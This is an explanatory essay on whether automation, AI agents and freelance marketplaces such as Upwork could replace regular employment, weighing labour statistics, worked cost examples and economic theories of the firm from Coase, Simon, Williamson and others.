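# Could automation replace regular jobs with freelance skill marketplaces?

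## Jobs, freelancing and online marketplaces

A freelancer is a self-employed person who sells a skill, such as translation, programming or design, by the project or by the hour. Freelancers have long found clients through acquaintances, advertisements and agencies. They can now also find them on skill marketplaces, websites such as Upwork and Fiverr where a client describes a project, picks a freelancer from among strangers and pays through the site. Most people who work for pay in rich countries instead hold a regular job, meaning an open-ended contract with an employer who directs the work, pays a wage and owes the worker certain legal protections.

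Some economists and technologists expect automation to move skilled work out of regular jobs and into networks of freelancers whom firms hire project by project. Software can help freelance marketplaces by making it cheaper to find, check and pay a stranger for a single piece of work. But it can also do the work itself, so that firms don't need to hire a freelancer for it.

### What would count as a shift

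The clearest sign of a shift from regular jobs to freelancing would be a growing share of people whose main income comes from freelance work, since many other measures of freelancing can rise while regular jobs stay the same. The US government has collected data on this at intervals since 1995. In the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Contingent jobs and alternative work arrangements* (2024), the share of American workers who are independent contractors (a wider category that includes freelancers) in their main job stays between 6.3 and 7.4 per cent throughout the period. A shift would have to raise the share above that range and keep it there.

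Estimates of how many people freelance depend on whether they count only main jobs. The economist Andrew Garin (2024), in *Is gig work transforming the labor market?*, reports that in most data sources 5 to 10 per cent of full-time, full-year workers freelance as their main job. The figure passes 15 per cent when it covers everyone, including part-timers, who did any freelance or self-employed work in the past year. Some surveys also count people who sold used belongings or mowed a neighbour's lawn. The larger figure therefore includes people who still have regular jobs, such as a salaried programmer who takes on an evening project.

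Headcounts also don't show how much freelancers earn. A few thousand well-paid specialists might change how an economy organises its work far more than a million people earning pocket money would. A rising share of total pay going to freelancers would therefore be a second sign, and in some ways a better one.

The most direct evidence would come from companies that close a post, such as a designer's, and buy the same work one project at a time. The World Economic Forum's *The gig economy is changing the way we work* (2016) described similar moves, which it attributed to cost pressure and the wish for speed. It also described companies using platforms to get digital skills they could not find through ordinary hiring. This second practice adds projects to a marketplace without replacing a job, so a busy marketplace is weak evidence that firms are replacing employees.

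### Who carries the slack

The legal distinction between an employee and an independent contractor depends largely on who directs the work. An independent contractor is a self-employed person who sells services to clients and falls outside most employment law. The US tax authority, the IRS (2017), gives the general rule that the payer has the right to control only the result of a contractor's work, not what the contractor does or how. An employer has the right to tell an employee when to work, where, and with which tools, and that right counts even if the employer never uses it. A worker whom a firm trains in its own methods is probably an employee, because contractors usually use their own. Other countries draw the line differently, and courts everywhere argue about where it falls.

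Jobs and freelancing differ in who bears the cost of slow periods. If a firm has a web designer on staff but no design work in August, it generally still pays her regular wage. A contractor who charges a flat fee per job earns nothing in a month without work, and spends part of it looking for the next job, unpaid. However, he can serve several clients at once, and if he finishes a fixed-price job in half the expected time, he still earns the full fee.

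A freelancer also buys his own laptop and software, and is more likely than an employee to have unreimbursed expenses. He usually learns new tools in his own time and at his own expense. Businesses generally give contractors no insurance, pension, holiday pay or sick pay. In the United States, an employer withholds income tax from wages and pays social security, Medicare and unemployment taxes on them, whereas a contractor pays self-employment tax himself. A freelance rate of $50 an hour and a wage of $50 an hour are therefore quite different incomes.

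Not every employee is well covered, though. In the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Contingent and Alternative Employment Arrangements Summary* (2024), only 54.4 per cent of workers in traditional arrangements had health insurance through their employer in July 2023. Garin adds that firms can make jobs more precarious without turning anyone into a contractor, for instance by hiring through temporary staffing agencies.

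Some arrangements combine freelance marketplaces with regular employment. An employer of record is a company that legally employs a worker on behalf of the client who directs the work. Upwork (2026) told investors in its third-quarter call that it already sells this service in the United States and Canada, and that it was buying a company called WorkMotion to offer it worldwide. A client can go to a freelance marketplace company for temporary help and get a worker who is legally an employee, so a count of contractors alone would miss that worker.

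### One project from posting to rating

Upwork publishes enough about its procedures to follow a single job through them. Say a small firm wants someone to redesign its ten-page website.

The client writes a sentence or two about the aim, and Upwork turns this into a job post that the client can edit. A good post gives the scope, deadline, required skills and budget, and describes what success would look like. Since August 2026, clients have also been able to use an AI agent to draft the post or search for freelancers from inside a tool such as Claude or ChatGPT.

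Freelancers then send proposals outlining how they would do the work. They pay for applications with tokens called Connects, which Ruul's guide for freelancers, *How does Upwork work?*, lists at $0.15 each. The client can also search profiles and invite freelancers directly.

The client now has to choose among freelancers it has never met. It can look at each freelancer's portfolio, history on the site and reviews from earlier clients, then message or interview the few who look promising. Upwork's own AI tool, Uma, highlights parts of each profile and can collect recorded video answers to the client's questions. Economists would call all of this skill signals, meaning anything a client reads as evidence of ability. According to Upwork, most clients hire within three days of posting a job.

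For a job with a clear end product, the two sides would normally agree a fixed price and split the work into milestones. The client pays for each milestone in advance into escrow, which holds the money until the client approves the work. This helps strangers do business, because the designer knows the money is there before handing over pages and the client sees the pages before releasing it. According to Comparably's *Upwork FAQs*, the freelancer receives the money 14 days after submission if the client neither approves the work nor asks for changes. Upwork also offers help with disputes.

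Upwork recommends an hourly contract for ongoing work or for a project that may change. The freelancer logs hours, Upwork bills the client each week, and the client can dispute the hours before the bill becomes final. Under either type of contract, the client's feedback appears on the freelancer's profile, where future clients can read it.

Upwork charges both the client and the freelancer. Clients pay a fee on top of the price, which is 3 or 5 per cent on the basic plan and 8 or 10 per cent on the Business Plus plan. Upwork takes between 0 and 15 per cent from the freelancer. That rate varies by contract, but freelancers see it before they bid, and it stays fixed once the contract begins. On a $1,000 website, with fees of 5 per cent for the client and 10 per cent for the designer, the client spends $1,050 and the designer receives $900. Upwork keeps $150, or about 14 per cent of what the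 client spent. At the highest rates, it would keep $250 of the $1,100 the client spent.

Freelancers who know the fee can raise their price to cover it. They divide the hourly pay they want to keep by one minus the fee rate, so a designer who wants to keep $20 an hour under a 10 per cent fee charges $22.22. Clients may not be willing to pay the higher rate.

Marketplaces usually report their size as gross services volume, the total clients spend through the platform before it takes its fee. Upwork's gross services volume was $914 million in the third quarter of 2026. Its revenue was $186 million, roughly a fifth of that, though this includes income beyond the two service fees.

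### Drivers, pieceworkers and freelancers

Platform gig work is a much broader term than online freelancing because it includes any paid work that people arrange through an online platform, such as driving and delivery. The ILO's *Convention concerning decent work in the platform economy* (2026), a treaty from the United Nations labour agency, is about as broad. It covers people who provide a service for pay through such a platform, online or in person, whatever their employment status.

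Statisticians prefer a narrower definition of platform work. In the OECD's *Handbook on Measuring Digital Platform Employment and Work*, the platform has to control or organise essential parts of the work, such as access to clients, evaluation or payment. This definition includes a project on Upwork but not a consultation over Zoom. Doctolib, a French site for booking doctors, is a borderline case because it matches patients with doctors but does not rate either of them.

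Polivka's *The What and How of Measuring Digital Platform Work*, a paper from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, arranges platforms by who decides whom the worker works for. Ride-hailing apps such as Uber are at one end. An algorithm pairs the driver with the passenger, and with few exceptions both must accept the match. Delivery apps such as DoorDash give workers slightly more choice, with a short list of nearby jobs. Some of these workers fit what the OECD calls dependent contractors, people who have a commercial contract but depend on a platform that controls their access to clients, sets their price or monitors how they work.

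On Amazon Mechanical Turk, a client posts a large batch of small piecework tasks, often called microtasks, such as tagging pictures, and workers choose the ones they like from a long list. The client can require a minimum rating but has little other say over who does the work. On Upwork, by contrast, freelancers bid for a project, the two sides can negotiate, and the client selects one person. On 99designs, which runs design contests, several designers submit work for the same brief and the client picks the winner. Eurofound, the European Union's agency for research on working conditions, classes both Upwork projects and 99designs contests as specialist online work in which the client does the selecting.

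Some freelancers use no platform at all, such as a consultant who relies on referrals or an illustrator with three steady publishers. The World Economic Forum judged in 2016 that self-employed people in most countries still mainly found work directly or through older intermediaries such as staffing firms. Official counts of independent contractors include these freelancers, but also many builders, cleaners and people in real estate.

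Writers often apply findings about one of these groups to another, most commonly findings about growth. Garin and two colleagues found in US tax records that the number of people with income from gig apps rose dramatically from 2014, and that driving and delivery accounted for the entire rise. This growth is therefore not evidence that designers are leaving their jobs. The barriers to entry also differ. Almost anyone with a clean car and a clean record can start driving, whereas a new designer on Upwork has to persuade a client to choose her over people with years of reviews.

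Evidence about how AI affects one kind of platform work is also a poor guide to other kinds. Polivka suggests that researchers studying AI's effect on platform work should look only at online work, because in-person services are much harder to automate. A statistic that pooled drivers with translators could hide a collapse in demand for translation if demand for drivers held steady. Even within online work, demand for microtasks could fall without a fall in demand for larger projects, where clients may be paying for judgement as much as for output.

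A legal ruling based on how closely an app controls its drivers may have little bearing on a freelancer who sets her own price, perhaps for a client in another country. Average earnings figures mix people who live on platform work with people who do it occasionally, and Garin finds that it is the main source of income for only about a quarter of those who do any in a given year. Marketplace records miss the work that clients give directly to freelancers they already know. When the number of projects on a marketplace falls, the work may have gone to software, to an employee or to a freelancer the client now hires directly.

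### Four forecasts

The boldest forecast is that automation and marketplaces will make hiring by the project so easy that freelance networks replace many regular jobs. The consultancy Deloitte anticipated this future in *The gig economy* (2016), when it asked how to manage a business whose people are mostly not its employees. Others expect regular employment to last because firms will still need people they can direct, train and keep. Still others expect AI to shrink the marketplaces first, because short, well-specified online projects are among the easiest work to automate. Critics of the platforms think the marketplaces may well grow but harm workers through gaps in pay, safety and social security like those Human Rights Watch describes in *ILO Adopts Landmark Treaty on Gig Work* (2026).

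## The case that freelance networks will replace many jobs

In 1998 Thomas Malone and Robert Laubacher, management researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), published a Harvard Business Review article about what they called the "e-lance economy". An e-lancer is a freelancer who finds work and collaborates over electronic networks. As Microsoft's *E-Lance Economy* summarizes the idea, the basic unit of this economy is the individual, not the corporation. Contractors join temporary networks to produce and sell something. When they finish, the network dissolves and they look for the next assignment.

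Malone (2004), in *The Future of Work*, traced changes in how businesses are organised to the falling cost of communication. Until the 1800s most businesses were small and local. The telegraph and the telephone then let managers run large firms from the centre. Email and the internet, he argued, now give ordinary workers enough information to make their own decisions, so in some cases a loose network of e-lancers can do what a big company used to do, and do it better. He expected even more centralisation where economies of scale are overwhelming, as in some semiconductor manufacturing, but elsewhere he was willing to take decentralisation a long way. Spinuzzi (2006), in a review of the book that Malone's essay summarises, quotes him asking what would happen if most businesses consisted of one person.

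E-lancers would still need things employers provide, such as health cover, pensions, training and companionship. Malone and Laubacher (2000), in *Viewpoint*, proposed that workers get these from "guilds", membership organisations they would stay in as they moved between assignments. Members would contribute part of their income in good times and receive a guaranteed minimum in bad times. Because an out-of-work member would cost the others money, they would have a reason to help her find work or learn a new skill. Malone and Laubacher's model was the Screen Actors Guild, where as much as 30 per cent of members' base pay went into a benefits fund. Comment's *Guilds from the dot com ashes* observed that Laubacher's examples came almost entirely from highly skilled or specialised occupations, so it is unclear how a guild of data-entry clerks, for example, would pay for itself.

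Arun Sundararajan of New York University wrote the 2016 book *The Sharing Economy*. Sundararajan (2017), in *The Future of Work*, an article for the International Monetary Fund's magazine, predicted that digital platforms and AI together would sharply reduce traditional employment. If jobs were going to break up anyway, he wanted most workers to run a "business of one" that owned a little capital. He called this crowd-based capitalism. His best example was Airbnb, where about 3 million hosts set their own prices and looked after their own guests, while the platform supplied the customers, the brand and some of the standards. Similarly, someone who would once have joined a law firm as an associate might instead run a tiny firm on a legal platform, which would bring her corporate clients while AI helped with the research.

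### The argument step by step

Malone, Laubacher, Sundararajan and today's advocates stress different things, but their arguments fit together:

1. Firms employ people because buying the same work on the market costs time and money.
2. Online platforms and AI lower those costs.
3. Automation splits jobs into separate tasks and makes a firm's needs change faster.
4. AI lets one person do work that used to take a team.
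5. Firms will therefore buy more of their skilled work by the project.

If automation lets one person do a team's work, that favours freelancers mainly where the work no longer fills a year. Otherwise, a firm could simply employ that person. A firm that once kept five designers busy may need one for ten weeks, and few designers would take a permanent job on those terms. A lone specialist also needs less coordination than a team, which removes one reason to keep everybody on the payroll.

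Splitting jobs into tasks can hurt freelancers too. Sundararajan himself pointed out that once firms contract out the tasks in a job, they can automate each one as soon as the technology is ready. He hoped that owning capital would partly protect people, since a freelancer who automates her own work keeps the gain. This works only if clients keep buying from her when they could use the same software themselves.

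### The make-or-buy rule

The economist Ronald Coase argued in 1937 that firms exist because markets are costly to use. A firm that buys work from outsiders has to find a supplier, agree terms, check the work and settle any disputes. Economists call the costs of doing this transaction costs. A firm that employs someone avoids most of them but takes on organising costs, such as those of managing and coordinating staff and keeping them through slack periods. As IMD (2026), a Swiss business school, explains Coase's theory, a firm grows until organising one more transaction inside costs as much as carrying it out through the market.

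For any one piece of work, the rule is to buy from outside when

price + transaction costs < wage + organising costs.

Firms make this comparison separately for each activity. AIER, an American economic research institute, gives the example of a manufacturer that may well make the metal housing for its product but probably buys its wire and fuses, and almost certainly doesn't own the farm that grows the wheat for its canteen's sandwiches. A fall in transaction costs would therefore first affect work where the costs of doing it in-house and buying it were already close.

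Suppose a kitchen appliance maker needs 30 product manuals a year, and each takes a technical writer 40 hours, for a total of 1,200 hours. A full-time writer works 1,800 hours a year and costs the firm $40 an hour, including taxes and benefits. She has no manual to write for 600 hours, which costs the firm $24,000, and managing her costs another $6,000. Each manual therefore costs $1,600 for the writing and $1,000 in organising costs.

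A freelancer charges $50 an hour, since she has to cover her own idle time, so a manual costs $2,000. A manager at the firm also spends 12 hours per manual writing the brief, comparing candidates, agreeing terms and checking the result, which costs $720 at $60 an hour. The marketplace charges the firm a 5 per cent fee of $100. At these prices, employing the writer is cheaper. But if an AI agent did most of the manager's work, leaving 4 hours of it, the freelancer would be cheaper.

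| Who writes the manual | Pay for the writing | Organising or transaction costs | Total per manual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employee | $1,600 | $1,000 | $2,600 |
| Freelancer, manager does the hiring and checking | $2,000 | $820 | $2,820 |
| Freelancer, AI agent does most of it | $2,000 | $340 | $2,340 |

The freelancer's price is the same in both cases. On these numbers the firm should switch once transaction costs fall below $600 a manual.

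The result depends heavily on the writer's idle time. If the firm needed 45 manuals a year, she would be busy for all 1,800 hours and each manual would cost about $1,733. A freelancer charging $2,000 would then cost more, even if hiring her took no effort. So cheaper hiring mostly threatens jobs that have a lot of idle time or need different skills at different times of the year.

AI can also create that slack. Suppose it cuts the time needed to write a manual from 40 hours to 10, and the firm has no other work for its writer. She still costs $78,000 a year, or $2,600 a manual. A freelancer would charge $500 a manual, and the total would be $1,245 even if the manager still spent 12 hours on each one. The firm would switch to freelancers even though hiring them had become no easier. The freelancer would need to write four times as many manuals to earn what she did before.

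The example assumes that organising costs stay fixed. AI may well lower them too, and the firm's choice depends on whether they fall more than the costs of contracting with freelancers.

### What AI agents could do for a client

An AI agent is software that can pursue a goal over many steps, such as searching, exchanging messages and making payments, without a person directing each one. In *The Coasean Singularity*, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) expect such agents to lower the costs of search, communication and contracting. Their reason is that many transaction costs are labour costs (Horton, Shahidi and colleagues, 2025, slides on the same work). In the manuals example, $720 of the $820 was a manager's time.

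A person looking for a freelancer reads only a handful of profiles, but an AI agent could assess thousands because its time has no other use. Shahidi and colleagues list freelance hiring, along with dating and rental housing, among the markets with too many candidates for anyone to examine. They expect people to adopt agents early in markets that already have large matching platforms, and they name Upwork as an example.

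Negotiation would also change. People usually want to finish bargaining quickly, but an agent is limited mainly by computing power, so it could start early, bargain with many freelancers at once and continue for weeks. A firm that hires a technical writer once a year is normally at a disadvantage against a writer who agrees terms every month. An agent that draws on millions of past transactions could remove that disadvantage. After the hire, the agent could keep checking progress for far less than the cost of a manager's time.

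Agents might also make it practical to use better ways of matching people. Shahidi and colleagues discuss deferred acceptance, a procedure that David Gale and Lloyd Shapley published in 1962. In a freelance marketplace where each client wants one freelancer, every client would rank the freelancers and every freelancer would rank the clients. Each client then makes an offer to its first choice. Each freelancer provisionally holds the best offer she has received and rejects the rest, and the rejected clients go on to their next choice. When there are no more offers to make, the provisional matches become final. No client and freelancer will then both prefer each other to the match they got.

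Nobody wants to rank thousands of strangers, so marketplaces such as Upwork use simpler recommendation systems. These often point everyone to the same few "best" candidates and leave many people unmatched. An AI agent could build a full ranking from a paragraph or two about what its user wants.

An agent would first have to understand what the client wants, and some wants are much easier to state than others. Shahidi and colleagues contrast a house seller, who mostly cares about price and speed, with a buyer, who may care about dozens of things. Hiring someone to translate a parts catalogue is probably more like selling a house, while commissioning a new brand identity is more like buying one. If so, agents would make routine projects cheaper to buy well before they made work that depends on taste cheaper.

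Making a marketplace easier for each person to use can also make it harder for everyone else. When applying for work takes no effort, employers may receive so many tailored applications that choosing among them becomes harder than before. Sellers may respond to buying agents by making their prices harder to compare. A marketplace that supplies its own agent could steer clients towards the options it prefers. Shahidi and colleagues say the overall effect on welfare is an open question. They also note that many economists once expected the internet to eliminate price differences between sellers by making search easy, and that it largely did not.

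The strongest current freelance forecasts go further. Blockworks, which publishes a finance newsletter, reads *The Coasean Singularity* as describing a world where much of what firms do no longer needs to happen inside them. In *Carlos Perez on How AI Agents May Dissolve the Corporation*, Perez calls Upwork a clunky early prototype of the markets to come. In the paper itself, Shahidi and colleagues predict "significant shifts" in what firms make and what they buy once agents can do these jobs well and cheaply. They don't estimate how large the shifts would be or how many employees would become freelancers.

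### Companies made of strangers

Even if hiring were free, a firm might doubt that a group of strangers could do complicated work together. Valentine, Retelny and colleagues (2017) tested this in *Flash Organizations* with three projects staffed from Upwork. Their earlier attempts had followed a fixed plan of tasks and kept failing on open-ended goals because nobody could specify every step in advance. So they built a platform called Foundry that organised freelancers the way a company organises staff, with roles, teams and bosses.

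The idea of using roles came from film crews and disaster response teams. A boom operator can work with a camera crew she has never met because everyone knows what a boom operator does. In Foundry, the project's leader created a role such as "Android developer", and the software emailed every suitable person on a list of approved freelancers. The first to respond had ten minutes to read the details and accept. A walkthrough of under five minutes then explained the project and the new worker's place in it.

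Anyone in the organisation could propose changing it by copying the current plan, editing the tasks, roles or reporting lines, and sending the edited version to the person one level up, who accepted or rejected it. Programmers use the same method to propose changes to shared code.

The researchers recruited three leaders from outside their team, none an expert in online freelancing, and gave each a budget and six weeks. A medical student wanted an app that ambulance crews could use to report injuries to the hospital before arriving. A group of game makers wanted a storytelling card game. An employee of the consulting firm Accenture wanted a website for planning client workshops.

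All three projects finished on time. Together they used 93 freelancers in 24 teams, who worked 3,261 hours and wrote 52,000 lines of code. The ambulance app cost $46,191, the workshop site $36,604 and the card game $6,650, or about $27 per hour worked across all three. Automatic hiring took a median of 13.7 minutes, compared with 15 hours when leaders interviewed candidates themselves and 14 to 25 days for conventional employers.

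The organisations changed constantly. Valentine and colleagues counted 566 approved changes to their structures, more than two thirds of which came from team leads. The game makers hired twelve poets to write verses for the cards, found the tone uneven, and hired another to make the set consistent. With a week left, they decided they also wanted a mobile app and hired a new team to build it. The medical student couldn't find an expert on American health privacy law on Upwork, so he hired a web security engineer in Egypt, who taught himself the rules with help from a university compliance officer. In Accenture's project, feedback from early users forced a redesign, and the teams had to settle for a less ambitious site.

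This is good evidence that strangers can finish a complex project quickly. It is much weaker evidence that firms would do better with them than with employees, because the researchers didn't give the same briefs to ordinary teams. They say they set out to show that the approach was possible, not that it was better. Three outside experts judged the results acceptable, meaning at least average for similar products.

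The hiring times also leave out a lot of vetting. Before a freelancer could get on a list, she had to complete a test task of one to three hours, and an expert had to review it. Someone would have to pay for that in a real market, and even then the fit between worker and task was somewhat unpredictable. The leaders were also spending the researchers' money, so the experiment can't show whether a company would have spent its own this way.

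In practice, the leaders rehired freelancers who already knew the project, because newcomers had to learn it first, and each organisation built up a set of regular members over its six weeks. Valentine and colleagues accept that strangers work less effectively than teams who know each other. They expect conventional firms to keep an advantage where work depends on years of accumulated knowledge, such as work on Google's enormous code base. They also warn that carelessly designed flash organisations could drive down wages.

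Malhotra (2021) has since argued that some future companies will put such crowds at the centre of their work and give them whole problems that nobody has yet divided into modules. The three projects provide some support for that idea, at least for prototypes.

### Forecasts from the 1990s and 2010s

The idea is older than the word "e-lance". In 1987, Malone and his co-authors predicted that computers would lead economies to rely more on markets and less on hierarchies. The Economist's *Why collaborative thinking beats individual smarts* judged that evidence for this was "now everywhere". But a firm can use markets more without using freelancers more. IMD credits Indian IT companies with much of the outsourcing boom of the 2000s, and a programmer at one of those companies is still an employee. The make-or-buy rule covers what a firm does for itself, not whether its outside supplier is one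 person or a company of fifty thousand.

Malone and Laubacher were often more careful than later retellings suggest. In *Two Scenarios for 21st Century Organizations*, Laubacher and Malone (1997) described two opposite futures, one of shifting networks of small firms and one of all-encompassing companies, which they called "virtual countries". They presented both as possibilities, not predictions. An MIT conference announcement that Webster (1999) posted on the news site Linux Today said only that the 21st century "may usher in" the e-lance economy. By 2000 the two researchers believed that "many more people" would work as e-lancers, but they didn't say how many or by when.

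Others at the time disagreed about what would happen to large firms. The economist Paul Krugman, in *The Ascent of E-Man*, noted that big companies' share of employment had been falling steadily and that markets had been gaining ground on them for two decades. The technology writer Kevin Kelly, in *From Places to Spaces* (1998), thought networks would help giant companies as much as solo workers, and imagined a consultancy with a million staff.

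The forecasts of the 2010s were more confident and urgent. Worth, a business magazine, announced that many traditional office jobs would "soon be a relic of the 20th century". *What Are Flash Organizations* (Hoffmann, 2017) reports that John Chambers, the former head of the network equipment maker Cisco, said in 2015 that there would soon be huge companies with only two employees, the chief executive and the chief information officer. MIT Technology Review (2015) described a company that was already a little like this. Versata, a Texas firm, bought and restructured struggling software companies around the world with almost no full-time employees. One of its contractors was a lawyer who worked for Versata instead of taking the usual law firm job.

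Sundararajan didn't name a year either, but he cited estimates that the United States had 40 to 68 million independent workers in a labour force of 160 million. He also cited a JPMorgan Chase study in which the share of adults who had ever earned money through platforms rose from 0.5 per cent at the end of 2013 to 4 per cent by mid-2016. These numbers included people with side incomes, Uber drivers and Airbnb hosts, so they are weak evidence about whether skilled employees were becoming freelancers.

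The 2015 claims that freelance networks would soon replace office jobs have not come true. The share of Americans working mainly as independent contractors stayed within a narrow range in every government survey from 1995 to 2023, a period that covers nearly all of these forecasts. Freelance marketplaces grew, but the share of Americans who freelanced for a living did not grow with them. The Oxford Internet Institute's *How freelance labour platforms will reshape the world of work* (2021) reports that online labour platforms had grown 60 per cent since 2017, though those years included the start of the pandemic.

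Blockworks argues that earlier technology left so much work inside firms because it couldn't make decisions. A website can display a price and an email can carry a contract, but companies still had to pay people to decide which price to accept and what the contract should contain. AI agents can make those decisions. If that ability was what was missing, the old forecasts were early rather than wrong. Upwork opened its marketplace to clients' agents only in August 2026, three years after the latest of those government surveys, so the long flat record doesn't yet show whether agents will move work out of firms.

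## The case that regular employment will last

In *The Nature of the Firm*, Coase (1937) asked why firms normally coordinate production by giving orders instead of relying on prices. When a worker moves from one department to another, he wrote, it is because somebody told him to, not because prices changed. He mentioned weavers in the Lancashire cotton industry of the 1930s as a case where prices coordinated some of the work that managers coordinate elsewhere. A weaver there could rent power and workshop space and get looms and yarn on credit.

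His main answer was that one lasting employment contract replaces a long series of smaller ones. Suppose a company runs 20 projects a year and each needs five people. With freelancers, it would have to agree on 100 contracts a year, even if it always hired the same five people. With employees, it needs only five contracts, which carry over into the next year.

AI agents threaten this reason for employment more directly than any other, because their advocates expect them to find people and agree terms. The reason still applies to work that comes in very small pieces. An office manager might ask a colleague six times a day to check a figure or ring a supplier, and even if hiring someone took only two minutes, that would be longer than some of those tasks take.

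Tax can favour employment too. In Coase's example, a sales tax falls on work a firm buys but not on the same work done by its own employees. He thought such rules made firms larger, but he doubted they were the reason firms exist.

### Hiring before the tasks are known

A firm often wants to secure someone's help for a long period before it knows what it will need. Coase observed that the contract then states only the limits of what the employer may ask, and the employer decides the details later. Simon's *A Formal Theory of the Employment Relationship* (1951) models the choice between a sales contract, in which the worker agrees to a particular task, and an employment contract, in which she lets the employer pick the task.

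Suppose a museum will need a writer next month for either exhibition labels or a grant application, with equal odds of each. The task it turns out to need will be worth $5,000, and the other will be worth $1,000. If the museum commissions the labels now, it gets $3,000 of value on average, compared with $5,000 if it can choose the task next month. A writer who finds both tasks equally easy loses nothing by letting the museum choose later, so employment suits both sides.

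If she hates writing grant applications, the museum might order her to write one even if doing so helps the museum only slightly and makes her much worse off. *Use and Abuse of Authority* (Bartling, Fehr and Schmidt, 2012) calls this problem employer moral hazard and credits Simon with first describing the trade-off between it and flexibility. This hazard is one reason for a contract to limit what a boss can demand.

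The museum could also wait a month and hire a freelancer for whichever task it needs. Raith (2023) argues in *Employee or Contractor?* that markets adapt to changing needs as well as bosses do. An independent IT specialist and one on the payroll will both work on the database if the firm needs it that day. But in his model the contractor can decline or demand a surcharge, whereas the employee has promised to be available at an agreed wage.

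That promise is valuable when neither side knows how much the other stands to gain. Say a day's work is worth $800 to a firm, and the worker's other options that day are equally likely to be worth $200 or $600 to her. The firm can't tell which. An offer of $600 always succeeds and leaves the firm with $200. An offer of $200 leaves it with $600 but succeeds only half the time, for an average of $300. The firm therefore offers $200, and on half of all days, work worth doing doesn't get done. If the firm employed her instead, it might pay her $450 a day, since her other options average $400. She would then work every day, and the firm would earn $350 each day.

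The extra $50 is what Raith calls an obedience wage premium. In his model, the employer's only sanction is dismissal, so the job has to be good enough that she doesn't want to lose it. The premium can be smaller when the two sides deal with each other often, so employment has the greatest advantage for work that a firm needs nearly every day. Employment also has an advantage when two workers depend on each other, because a firm that buys their time day by day must pay more to make sure both turn up.

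Day-by-day hiring works better than regular employment when many people can do the same task. Raith's example is Uber, where at least one driver will probably accept a low offer. The same is nearly true of a marketplace with thousands of competent translators, but not of one where only three people understand a particular hospital's network.

Clients can also pay for availability without employing anybody. In *L'autorité ne fait pas le contrat de travail*, Chaserant (2010) interprets Simon's employment contract as a one-off contract plus a call option, the right to buy something later on terms agreed today. A freelancer sells a similar right when she accepts a monthly retainer and keeps two days free for a client. The need for availability is therefore a reason to keep regular jobs mainly where a firm wants most of someone's week or needs her at a few minutes' notice.

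### Knowledge that ties two sides together

A client can start with many bidders and end up with only one realistic supplier. Suppose fifty programmers bid to write a wholesaler's stock-control software. Two years later, only the winner understands the system. If a replacement would need 300 hours at $80 an hour to learn it, the winner could raise her price by almost $24,000 and still cost less than a replacement. The wholesaler has power over her as well, since much of what she knows about its system is worth nothing to anyone else.

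Williamson (1981), in *The Economics of Organization*, used the term "asset specificity" for investments that are worth less outside a particular trading relationship. The investment can be in a location, in equipment such as a die that makes only one component, or in what people learn by doing a job. People can't foresee every dispute and settle it in a contract, and they can't always trust each other to settle disputes in good faith as they come up. Williamson therefore expected buyers and sellers who rely on such investments to look for an arrangement that would keep them together.

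Employment reduces bargaining over pay, though it doesn't end it. An employee who alone understands a software system can still ask for a raise, but her employer doesn't have to negotiate a new price every time it wants the system changed.

A lot of this knowledge is useful in only one firm. A claims handler at an insurance company learns which database holds the policies of a rival the company bought decades ago, and which colleague can explain them. A freelancer has little reason to spend unpaid months learning such things, and a client that pays her to learn them loses that money if she then takes other work. An open-ended job gives both sides more time to recover the time and money they put in. Even over six weeks, the leaders of the flash organisations kept rehiring freelancers who already knew the project.

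*The Buy-or-Build Decision, Revisited* (2026) reports broad empirical support for the related prediction that firms develop highly specific software in-house and buy generic software. A firm can use contractors for in-house development, so this is only indirect evidence about jobs.

However, Williamson's argument does not require the lasting relationship to be a job. A firm can keep the same freelancer for years, and she will learn its systems much as an employee would. Marketplace reviews also discourage some abuses. A programmer who disappears halfway through a project will probably have trouble finding another. Reviews may do less to prevent a steep price rise at renewal, which breaks no promise and may never be mentioned in one.

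AI may make this knowledge easier to pass on if a newcomer can question a tool with access to the whole code base. *The Headless Firm* (2026) argues that AI agents could shrink firms by making markets cheaper to use, though unevenly. For example, the cost of moving a firm's central records to another system could keep much of its work together even after software has split up the tasks. Jobs look safest where they depend on unrecorded knowledge, such as why an important customer left and what persuaded him to come back.

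### Work that is hard to measure

Some critics of paying teachers for their pupils' test scores fear that teachers will neglect curiosity and creative thinking. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, used this dispute to introduce a general problem. When an employer can measure only some parts of a job, rewarding those parts draws effort away from the rest.

Take a reporter who divides her time between writing articles, which her editor can count, and checking facts, which he can't. She receives a fixed sum plus a bonus rate, α, for each unit of measured output. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, the combined gain to the two sides is

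value of the work − cost of her effort − ½rα²σ²,

where r is how much she dislikes risk and σ² is how noisy the measurement is. The last term is the cost of making her pay depend partly on luck. But a bonus does harm even if she doesn't mind risk. Any positive α makes an hour of writing pay better than an hour of checking, so she stops checking. If unchecked articles are worthless, the best bonus is zero. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people will willingly do a certain amount of work for a fixed wage, and without that assumption a zero bonus would produce nothing.

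This explains fixed pay but not employment, since a client can also pay a freelancer a flat hourly rate. Employment also gives the employer the power to restrict a worker's other activities. A freelancer on a flat rate may have a second client who pays by results, and she will tend to shift her attention to that client's work. An employer can forbid her from working for anyone else, at least during working hours.

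The theory fits the way a publication might pay a freelance writer by the word and a staff reporter a salary. It also fits research Holmstrom and Milgrom cite on the American electronics industry. Many firms used their own sales staff in some districts and independent agents in others. The best predictor of whether a firm used its own staff was how hard it seemed to measure each person's sales. Firm-specific training made no significant difference, which is evidence against Williamson's explanation, although confidential information did matter.

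Better monitoring seems to have reduced self-employment in American trucking, even though a client that can measure quality should have less reason to employ the people it pays. A driver who owns his truck has a reason to treat it gently, whereas an employee may speed and then take a longer break. In the late 1980s, companies began installing on-board computers that recorded speed, acceleration and fuel use. Once they could check how employees drove, they had less need for drivers who owned their trucks. Baker and Hubbard (2004), in *Contractibility and Asset Ownership*, found that the share of tractor-trailers with owner-drivers fell from 14.6 per cent in 1987 to 10.1 per cent in 1992.

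Something else might have caused that fall, so Baker and Hubbard compared narrow segments of the industry, such as long-distance food haulage from California in refrigerated vans. Driver ownership fell more in segments where more trucks had the computers, especially on long hauls. Their main estimates use the 426 segments, out of 3,676, that had both kinds of driver in both years. A simpler model with every segment gave a small effect that was statistically indistinguishable from zero. They attribute this to the many segments that had no owner-drivers to begin with, where ownership could not fall.

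Ratings may give freelancers a reason to take care when nobody is watching, somewhat as owning their trucks did for drivers. If AI can check work as it happens, firms may be able to get the same care from employees.

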